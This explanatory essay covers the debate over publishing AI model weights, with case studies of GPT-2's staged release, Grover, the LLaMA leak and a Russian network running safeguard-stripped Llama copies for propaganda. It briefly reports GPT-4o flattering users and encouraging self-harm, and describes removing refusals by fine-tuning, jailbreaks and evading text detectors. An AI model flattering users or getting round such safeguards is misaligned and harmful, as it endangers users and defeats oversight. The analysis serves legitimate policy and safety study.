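# Publishing AI models and datasets: disinformation, fraud, arms races and the debate over open weights

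## What publishing a model or dataset gives away, and how to judge the added risk

An AI model that writes text or makes pictures is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train the model, the developer runs it on data (text, images or sound, much of it from the internet), and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the data better. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours on specialised chips, or about $6 million at the rental prices of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars.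 Anyone who obtains the weights gets the trained model and pays only for the download and the computers to run it.

Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples to change what it does. Fine-tuning can, for instance, improve a model in a minority language or at drafting contracts. Developers fine-tune their own models to refuse dangerous requests. They also use safeguards outside the weights, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and bans on abusers' accounts, but these work only while the model runs on computers the developer controls.

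Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, though most come without their training data or training code, and some carry licences that forbid certain uses. A published dataset does nothing until somebody pays to train a model on it. But unlike a model, a dataset can't be trained to refuse requests, and a licence is often the only restraint on what people build from it.

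### Degrees of access

There are several options between keeping a model secret and offering it as a free download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts them into six levels, using releases from 2018 to 2022. Solaiman wrote the paper while at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher, when announced |
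| Staged release | Use smaller or limited versions first and fuller ones later | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a website or app | Midjourney |
| API access | Send requests from their own software through a programming interface, and sometimes fine-tune through the developer's service | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run, inspect and alter the weights on their own machines | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
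| Fully open | Also obtain the training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, GPT-Neo |

Staged release differs from the other items in this list because it is a timetable for moving a model through different levels of access. Developers can lose control of that timetable. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model also leaked, in March 2023, when Meta was trying to restrict who could use it. Classifications also differ at the open end of the scale. Solaiman counted BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public, as fully open, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it a step lower because its licence restricts use.

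The largest step is from API access to downloadable weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, marks it with a red line, beyond which the developer can no longer update filters, cut off users or shut the system down. Kapoor and colleagues define an open model as one whose weights can be downloaded, whatever else the developer publishes with them. The European Union's AI Act partly exempts such models from its obligations.

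Arguments about whether to release a model or dataset often appeal to transparency, which can mean either disclosure or release. Disclosure means telling others what a model can do, what data went into it and how its developer tested it. Release means handing over the model or dataset itself. Either can happen without the other. Google described Imagen to the public and DeepMind described Gopher, but neither company released its model. A developer who posts weights with only a licence file has released a model but disclosed almost nothing, since the weights do not reveal where the data came from, who did the labelling or how much energy the training took. In practice the two tend to go together, and in a 2023 index of developers' transparency the major open developers generally did better than the closed ones. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper,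 O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still calls for openness about methods and test results as well as weights. Disclosure may be enough for someone who wants to check a company's safety tests, but studying how a model computes its answers requires the weights or something close to them.

### What the developer loses and what others gain

Two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues compared the two, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn it in the same way. Hosting platforms can delete their copies of a model,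 which deters casual users, but copies on private machines remain. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it.

Publishing a model also limits the developer's ability to monitor its use. The provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and ban accounts, but a developer can't see the requests people make to a model on their own computers. Filters that come with the download are trivial to switch off, and trained refusals are only a little harder to remove. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples undid "unlearning", a family of techniques for suppressing dangerous knowledge in a model. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken refusals by accident.

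Few criminals need to strip a model's safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai, point out that one skilled team can do it and republish the model for everyone else. They add that a closed provider can mark every output as machine-made, but a user with the weights can remove the marking. The safeguard most likely to survive is leaving hazardous material out of the training data. This holds up better against later retraining than teaching a model to refuse after it has learned the material, although a user can still supply the missing information along with the request.

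Closed models can also be misused. Users get round their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and fine-tuning through a paid service can weaken their safeguards. But the provider of a closed model has a chance to notice and respond.

Most of the benefits come from the same loss of control. A hospital or bank can run a downloaded model without sending patients' or customers' data to another firm, and a user can run it without a reliable internet connection. Researchers can trace the model's computations. They can also repeat an experiment years later on the same weights, which is difficult with closed models because developers retire old ones. Some studies need a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues mention a group that was simulating human behaviour, including toxic remarks, which most closed models would have suppressed. Defenders of computer networks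 can adapt a model and run it on their own systems during an attack.

Open weights also affect what customers pay and whom they depend on. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic whose models are cheaper and can be self-hosted and customised. Customers who choose these models give up rather little in quality, since leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). But a few suppliers still dominate the market for the chips that models run on, and open developers lack the records of users' conversations that closed developers use to improve their models. Some theorists also argue that openness speeds up races between developers.

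Developers who publish weights concede much of the case against doing so. In its abstract, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls safe open-weight models public goods but also says that they carry real misuse risks and that release is irreversible. The disagreement is over how large the risk is, and judging that requires a baseline for comparison.

### Marginal risk

The usual measure is marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools, including closed models, already allow. If a user could find a model's answer in an encyclopedia, that answer adds little risk, even if it looks alarming on its own. Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers led from Princeton and Stanford, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats.

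1. Identify the threat: which misuse, by whom, with what resources and by what method.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk: what open models add, given the answers to steps 2 and 3. The comparison may be with web search, older software or a closed model, and a closed model's safeguards deserve scrutiny too.
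5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition, with new defences as well as old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on two misuses and got opposite results. The first was sexual imagery of real people, made without their consent. The perpetrators, mostly individuals and online groups, already had photo editors and, later, face-swapping programs. One such program, a bot on the messaging service Telegram, produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models also let a person fine-tune a model to depict a particular woman and share it, after which people with no skill can use it. This had already harmed victims in several documented incidents. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so withdrawing them is not feasible, and the remaining defence is to act against the tailored versions and the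 distribution of the images. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. Later evidence supports this judgement. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The second misuse was the automated search for software flaws, which attackers had already been doing with automatic tools for years. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model, and they expected defenders to benefit at least as much as attackers because defenders have better access to their own systems. They therefore judged the marginal risk low in February 2024, but that judgement is now out of date. By 2026, as Zhang notes, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from public release because of its abilities in cybersecurity. Anyone using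 the framework now would have to redo steps 4 and 5 for this threat, and Kapoor and colleagues expected such revisions as models improved.

The group also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six left the analysis incomplete. This means those six studies could not establish how large the risks were, not that the risks were small. Both sides of the debate have sometimes confused the two. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

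Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to publish, because the framework does not estimate the benefits of a release or what people lose if a developer withholds a model. It also covers only harms that somebody has already thought of.

### Why attackers may gain more than defenders

An older argument applies to the fifth step, ease of defence. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing a piece of research helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent the misuse. They were responding to AI researchers who defended publication with reasoning taken from computer security. In that field, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the maker and later tells everyone. This makes sense there because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic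 updates carry it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret would not have protected anyone for long.

The argument for publishing a flaw is weaker when there is no easy way to patch it. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems around the world, lock by lock, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a bomb shelter.

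Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much of AI is closer to physical locks than to software, because the weaknesses it exposes are hard to fix. AI systems imitate things that people do, so their misuse tends to exploit social habits. In one fraud they cite, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited the way people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no one can remove with an update, or would want to. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening telephone calls would require surveillance and a lot of computing power, and would sometimes flag real people as fake.

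Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the attackers who gain most from publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to produce it. A gang with no technical ability gains nothing from a research paper, and a state with excellent laboratories gains little because it could do the work itself. The zone shifts with what a developer publishes. A paper helps near-experts, code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who could never have paid for the training. Defenders have a similar zone, but some of the most important ones, large technology companies, are above it because they would probably have found the same insight themselves.

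The two tentatively conclude from this that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They argue by analogy and from a few chosen cases, without measurements, and deliberately leave out the wider benefits of open science. Their argument also fits some misuses better than others. When a model finds flaws in software, the victims can install patches, and Tse and colleagues argue that open weights can strengthen defenders if defences spread faster than attackers' abilities grow. But a capable model finds many flaws, and experts in early polling cited by Zhang leaned towards expecting attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term.

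### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 1,000 gangs in some country defraud people by telephone (all figures here are made up). A gang that cannot clone voices cheats 5 people a year, and a gang that can clone them cheats 20. A company then publishes the weights of a good voice-cloning model, which 400 of the gangs are skilled enough to run. The harm the release adds depends on how many of those 400 could already clone voices.

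| | 40 gangs could already clone voices | 380 gangs could already clone voices |
|---|---|---|
| Victims a year before the release | 5,600 | 10,700 |
| Victims a year after it | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Victims added | 5,400 | 300 |
| Change if the release also lets banks stop one fraud in ten | 4,300 more | 800 fewer |

The marginal risk differs by a factor of 18 between the two columns, although the company publishes the same file and the country ends up with the same number of victims in both. The last row assumes that banks can study the published model and learn to block a tenth of all these frauds. In that case, the release adds victims in one column and reduces their number in the other. If Shevlane and Dafoe are right that such frauds seldom have a cheap remedy, that assumption is too optimistic and the release adds victims in both columns.

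The right-hand column can also mislead when the harms from several releases add up. Suppose the gangs acquired voice cloning through 18 successive releases by different companies, with each release bringing it to 20 more gangs. Each release adds 300 victims, so each company can honestly report a small marginal risk, but together the releases add 5,400 victims. Percentages make the problem harder to see, because 300 victims are just over 5% of the total at the first release and under 3% at the last. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures for this reason, and points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

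The choice of baseline, the situation a release is compared with, can decide how much risk the release appears to add. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with a world that already contains the riskiest models available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. The second baseline rises each time a riskier model is released. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose safety policies referred in some form to risk relative to competitors' models. Under some of these policies, a company could justify weakening its safeguards because a rival's were weaker. That reasoning assumes that criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using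 both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three assumptions.

In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe responded to a similar excuse from researchers, who argued that publishing did no harm because another group would soon publish the same thing. They suggested that researchers set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. In the invented example, that means taking responsibility for all 18 releases and their 5,400 victims.

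## GPT-2, released in stages for fear of disinformation

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a sentence or two of text for a page or more. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Researchers usually published their weights, but OpenAI withheld the largest version's, along with the training data and training code. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

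*Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post announcing GPT-2, listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. People already wrote all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would make them cheap to produce in bulk. GPT-2 was erratic, however. About half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the weights an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected the decision to limit who did so first and give everyone else some time to discuss the consequences.

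### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The plan to publish larger and larger versions came in May.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions; part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the risks; a model contract for sharing weights with researchers |
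| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI justified the May release of the 355-million-parameter version by arguing that many others could already train a model as good. This was an early argument from marginal risk, though it used models others could build as the baseline, an easier standard to meet than models they had already built.

OpenAI also arranged for four outside institutions to study the larger versions before releasing them to the public. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main account of the episode, gives the terms in an appendix. Partners had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Nothing suggests that OpenAI suppressed a result, but it chose the people who studied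 its decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing it over unflattering findings.

### The evidence behind the final release

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of one *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The ratings, combined into a score out of 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version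 and 6.91 for the largest. Some readers noticed blunders, such as a reference to two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited the small gap as a reason to publish the largest. But 200 readers per version were too few to rule out a real difference, and Kreps and McCain expected one to emerge with a bigger sample. OpenAI was also comparing its unreleased full model with a version it had published in August. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May version, and most of that gain came with the August version, which was already public when Kreps and McCain wrote up these results in October.

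The survey covered a single news story and had no human-written article for comparison. OpenAI reported in August that, in an earlier Cornell survey, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the samples for that survey. Neither survey measured whether the stories changed anyone's opinion.

In the second partner study, the centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tried to train GPT-2 to write propaganda. The researchers collected four sets of texts: manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist works. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each set, had each copy complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and collected about 50 passages from each. Counts of distinctive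 words, and a program that sorted passages by topic, showed that the copies had picked up the vocabulary and themes of their sources. There were some mistakes in the output, such as several lines attacking Christianity from the white supremacist copy, apparently because one of the manifestos repeated arguments against Christianity to rebut them.

This was evidence that the weights could be abused, since an extremist group needs weights, or a provider willing to train a model for it, to do the same. It did not show that the passages would recruit or persuade anyone, because the Middlebury researchers had measured vocabulary and a planned survey of human readers had not yet taken place.

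OpenAI also worked on detection, fine-tuning RoBERTa, another language model, to tell GPT-2's writing from ordinary web text. The detector was right about 95% of the time. Half of the test material was machine-written, and the detector's flags would be less reliable where machine-written text is rarer. If 100 of a website's 10,000 posts came from a machine, and the detector erred equally often in both directions, it would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, and it described the 95% detector as too weak to use alone.

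The figure also depended on how the text was generated. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and a separate rule picks one, for instance from only the 40 most likely. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on text generated with one rule could do no better than chance on text generated with another. Training on more varied text helped considerably, but passages shorter than about 70 words remained harder to classify. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76%.

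OpenAI's fourth finding was that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Its staff had monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Some people there discussed using GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Staff later saw discussion of spam and phishing but no code. This is reasonable evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, who do not plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this gap and noted that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Nobody could yet observe how the public would use the full model, because OpenAI had not released it. The findings were therefore equally consistent with caution having worked and with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous.

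### Grover and the case for sharing the generator

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, drew a different conclusion from the same fears. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* introduced Grover, a model with GPT-2's design trained on 120 gigabytes of news. Given a headline, a date and the name of a news site, Grover wrote an article to match. Paid raters scored articles from known propaganda sites at 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's rewrites of them at 2.42.

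The group then trained Grover and several other models to detect Grover's articles, using 5,000 of them and a large stock of real news. The largest Grover model told the two apart with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best of the other models. Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against a text generator was the generator itself, and that keeping generators private would leave the public with little recourse.

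The comparison overstates Grover's lead, because the winning detector had 1.5 billion parameters and none of its rivals had more than about 355 million. When Zellers and colleagues tested detectors of roughly that smaller size against the largest generator, Grover scored 79.5%, GPT-2 70.1% and Google's BERT 68%. Grover still won, but by about half the margin. The Grover detector also needed many examples from the attacker's model. With only 16 to 256 of them, it did little better than guessing, though accuracy rose to around 78% when the group added articles from a smaller Grover. That result favours publishing generators, because defenders can train detectors on a weaker model than the one they will face.

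OpenAI disagreed with the general claim. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa, which is not designed to generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 of the same size did. They added that publishing a generator also enables misuse, and that defences are not impenetrable. Their detector needed thousands of samples of GPT-2's output, but a developer can publish samples and withhold the weights, as OpenAI had done in May. Samples are less useful against someone who has the weights and fine-tunes them. Grover could identify news generated by the ordinary GPT-2 with 96% accuracy without training on any, yet it missed most of the text from the copies Middlebury had fine-tuned to produce extremist writing. It very rarely flagged human writing, and the Middlebury researchers suggested that a network would merit suspicion if even 1% or 2% of its posts were flagged. That works only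 if the detector wrongly flags a far smaller share of human posts, which their small sample could not establish.

The Grover group was more cautious in practice than in its arguments. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers explained that the team had published the smaller versions and given the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. Zellers thought the immediate danger was small because Grover's articles fell short of human quality and needed a lot of human direction, and because a serious adversary could train its own model, as the largest Grover had cost only $35,000. Checking every applicant took time, and Zellers was uneasy that the group had written the rules by itself.

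### The objections, and the copies

Many researchers reacted to the February announcement with irritation. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported accusations of a "media stunt", and Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open", in a post that Packt Hub reproduced. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had let journalists try the full model before researchers could, which produced headlines about a robot apocalypse, and that it had published a list of dangers without properly assessing them. EFF also feared that secrecy would harm research, since a great deal of work had followed from Google's publication of BERT only months earlier. If other large companies copied OpenAI, it warned, a field already concentrated in a few rich laboratories would become more so.

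EFF also criticized OpenAI's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure", which comes from the computer-security practice of withholding details of a flaw until it is patched. EFF argued that no patch could make the public less ready to believe a fluent article, so waiting would not make publication safe. Shevlane and Dafoe later took much the same premise as a reason for caution, but EFF expected society to adapt to convincing machine-written text once people could examine the model.

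Events most directly tested the objection that others would copy GPT-2 anyway. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that a copy would cost around $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. Howard, who had helped to develop the techniques behind such models, welcomed the pause but noted that it would exclude small organisations that might help with defence. They could not find $100,000, while a foreign government easily could for an election campaign. Howard did not claim to know whether OpenAI should publish.

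In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and a plan to publish it on 1 July. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) says the copy took about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 of Leahy's own money, with Google providing most of the computing power free. After talking to other researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Leahy decided against publishing. The copy was also poor. It had been easier to match OpenAI's hardware than its training settings, which were unpublished. *Addendum* reports that the copy scored 109 on a standard test of predicting text, against 8.6 for GPT-2 (lower is better), and Leahy doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2.

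Two master's students at Brown University succeeded in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described a full-size copy that scored about as well as the original on most tests, and they published its weights. Neither student had worked on language models before. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, and Google again supplied it. The team started from Grover's published code and reused most of its settings, which helped them copy GPT-2 sooner. They also published their reconstruction of the training data. People were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023).

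A comparable model was therefore public for about three months before OpenAI published its own in November. That last step added little risk, and OpenAI had delayed general access to a model of this quality by about six months. OpenAI admitted that others had released larger models by then, and said it had kept to its timetable to give the field one complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, its policy director, had answered critics similarly in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), saying that the field would need precedents for handling dangerous research and that somebody had to create the first ones. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the magazine that staged release had achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might be useful as a precedent. By 2024, according to Willison (2024), anyone could train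 the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

### Paid access, then a leak

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Instead of releasing the weights in stages, as it had with GPT-2, it kept the weights of every version private and sold access through a programming interface. This gave the company control over users that staged release had not. The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* warned that this control would let OpenAI decide who could use the best models, and that its prices might shut out academics, charities and activists. Paid access also carried a risk of misuse. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had called an easy public interface for mass-producing text a substantial threat, because people without the skill to run a model themselves could use it.

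Other companies wanted something between a paid service and a free download. In May 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, released OPT-175B. *In the Name of Openness* (Giansiracusa, 2022) described it as an open alternative to GPT-3, although Meta gave the weights of the largest version only to researchers who asked for them. In February 2023 Meta sent the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, in early March, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and anyone could then download them.

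OpenAI's staff had warned in 2019 that each additional partner made a premature release more likely. They limited that risk with GPT-2 by signing up four institutions. Meta had many more recipients, and a leak by any one of them was enough to make the weights public. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted or linked to the weights, but people kept sharing and modifying them. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network, later ran its own modified copies of Llama models to write fake news.

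## CopyCop, a Russian network that runs its own copies of Llama

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a covert Russian network that publishes false stories on websites made to look like local newspapers, political parties and fact-checking organisations. Its main aim is to weaken Western support for Ukraine. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by Insikt Group, the research division of the security company Recorded Future, counted more than 300 sites that the network had set up that year by September. Of these, 94 targeted Germany's election in February, at least 141 posed as French media and 35 posed as American local news. A fake fact-checking organisation published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before.

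Recorded Future considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan, a US citizen living in Moscow, runs the sites. He has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow organisation, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The US Treasury Department, which sanctioned the CGE in December 2024, said that CGE staff work directly with a GRU unit that oversees sabotage, political interference and cyberwarfare.

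Most articles on the sites are ordinary news that a language model has rewritten, often with a pro-Russian slant. They make each site look like a working newspaper. Occasionally a site carries an invented story, backed by a forged document, a faked video or a supposed whistleblower, and friendly influencers spread it on social media. In July 2025, a site imitating the French public broadcaster claimed that France had sold its controlling stake in the energy company EDF to a Ukrainian politician. By September, only six of the 35 American sites had carried such stories or attracted any mention on social media. The language model mostly produces the ordinary news, while the CGE, and sometimes Dougan, probably prepare the invented stories.

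### From copied articles to a private server

Before the operation used AI, a related site called DCWeekly, which posed as an American news outlet, spent its first two years copying articles word for word. It took most of them from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and replaced the source's name with its own. On 20 September 2023 the site began rewording articles instead of copying them, and one published that day ended with a note that it came from OpenAI's GPT-3. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DCWeekly that December, and similar sites appeared within months.

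Nobody outside the network knows exactly when it began to run its own models. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported that the GRU had helped to pay for servers to run them. The Treasury's announcement two months later also described a server for AI tools. According to GZERO Media's summary, *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network*, the CGE built the server to avoid detection by foreign web hosting companies. This motive is different from avoiding AI companies, because a web host can take down a propaganda site whether or not a machine wrote the articles. But running an open-weight model on a private server avoids supervision by both web hosts and AI companies.

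Dougan gave another reason at a round table in Moscow in January 2025, complaining that Western models were biased and amplified Russian news poorly. He had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune them on. To fine-tune a closed model, he would have had to show those articles to its provider.

### The evidence for Llama

There is good evidence that CopyCop hosts its own models. In March 2025, a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models, appeared on a domain linked to Dougan. In June, he told French journalists that the network did not rely on commercial AI services, and their footage showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. These findings fit the accounts from the Treasury and the Washington Post, but they don't show which model CopyCop uses, because both programs work with models from many developers.

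The best evidence that CopyCop uses Llama is what Dougan said at the round table, where he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's model, meaning one with its safeguards removed. He may have been boasting, but he had no obvious reason to name the wrong company.

Recorded Future tried to identify the version of Llama from model output left in a published article. On 19 February 2025, one of the fake American sites published output that included an offer to rewrite an article using information up to the model's "knowledge cutoff of January 2023". A knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data end. Recorded Future judged the closest match to be the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for which it gave a cutoff of March 2023. It then named the two most popular copies with their safeguards removed as likely candidates.

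Meta's documentation does not quite support this. The model card for Llama 3 gives a training data cutoff of March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter version and December 2023 for the 70-billion one. The card for Llama 3.1 gives December 2023 for every size. The date therefore points to the smaller Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Recorded Future probably wrote "3.1" by mistake, as it refers to Llama 3 elsewhere.

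Even with that correction, the two dates are two months apart, and Recorded Future acknowledges that models often give the wrong date for their own cutoff. A model fine-tuned on another model's answers can also give the other model's date. The popularity of a download is weak evidence of which one Dougan chose. CopyCop very likely hosts its own models and probably uses some version of Llama without safeguards, but the exact version is close to a guess.

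Recorded Future also found that the altered models seemed to make more mistakes. The operators requested articles in a fixed data format, but the output was sometimes a message that the request was unclear and more context was needed. The sites published these messages as news. Removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future judged that this probably made it harder for CopyCop to avoid detection.

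That explanation is plausible but untested. Recorded Future did not count mistakes per article before and after the change of model, or compare an altered model with an unaltered one of the same size. A small model is likely to follow complicated instructions less reliably than a large one, even if it is unaltered. DCWeekly had made similar mistakes with OpenAI's model in 2023, when it published notes explaining that an article was meant to favour Republicans or to sound cynical about NATO. In both periods, anyone who read the articles before publication would have caught the mistakes.

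### What a closed model did for DCWeekly

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, measured what DCWeekly gained from AI. They downloaded almost everything the site had published before its exposure, and used 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 to compare its output before and after the switch in September. DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch. They left the two months before the switch out of the baseline, because output had fallen then and including them would have exaggerated the increase.

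The site also began to draw on different sources, mainly Fox News and Russian state media, and used the model to translate the Russian articles into English. Its articles mentioned guns and crime more often, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

Wack and colleagues also report that the topics became more varied. A program estimated the share p of each article that belonged to each of 28 topics, and they used these shares to calculate the article's entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and highest for one spread evenly over all 28. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. They call this almost twice as high, but it is an increase of about 55%. Because this is an average over individual articles, it shows that a typical article mixed more topics. A site could cover a wide range of subjects and still score zero if each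 article kept to one.

The researchers surveyed 880 American adults to find out whether the articles had become less convincing, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Reading articles from either period made people agree more with the articles' main claims. The older articles had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

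DCWeekly had been copying its articles, which takes almost no time, so faster writing can't explain the rise in output. The model reworded the articles, so searching for a sentence no longer led to the original. It could also slant mainstream articles the way the operators wanted, so they no longer depended on a few partisan sites for material. Leftover notes show that the operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else inside the operation, such as staffing or budget, changed at the same time.

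DCWeekly achieved all this with a closed model. The study is therefore evidence of what AI adds to propaganda, but it provides little evidence of what open weights add. If the baseline for marginal risk includes closed models, these gains were already available without Llama. Self-hosting allowed CopyCop to keep them without depending on a company that could ban it.

### What monitoring costs a propagandist

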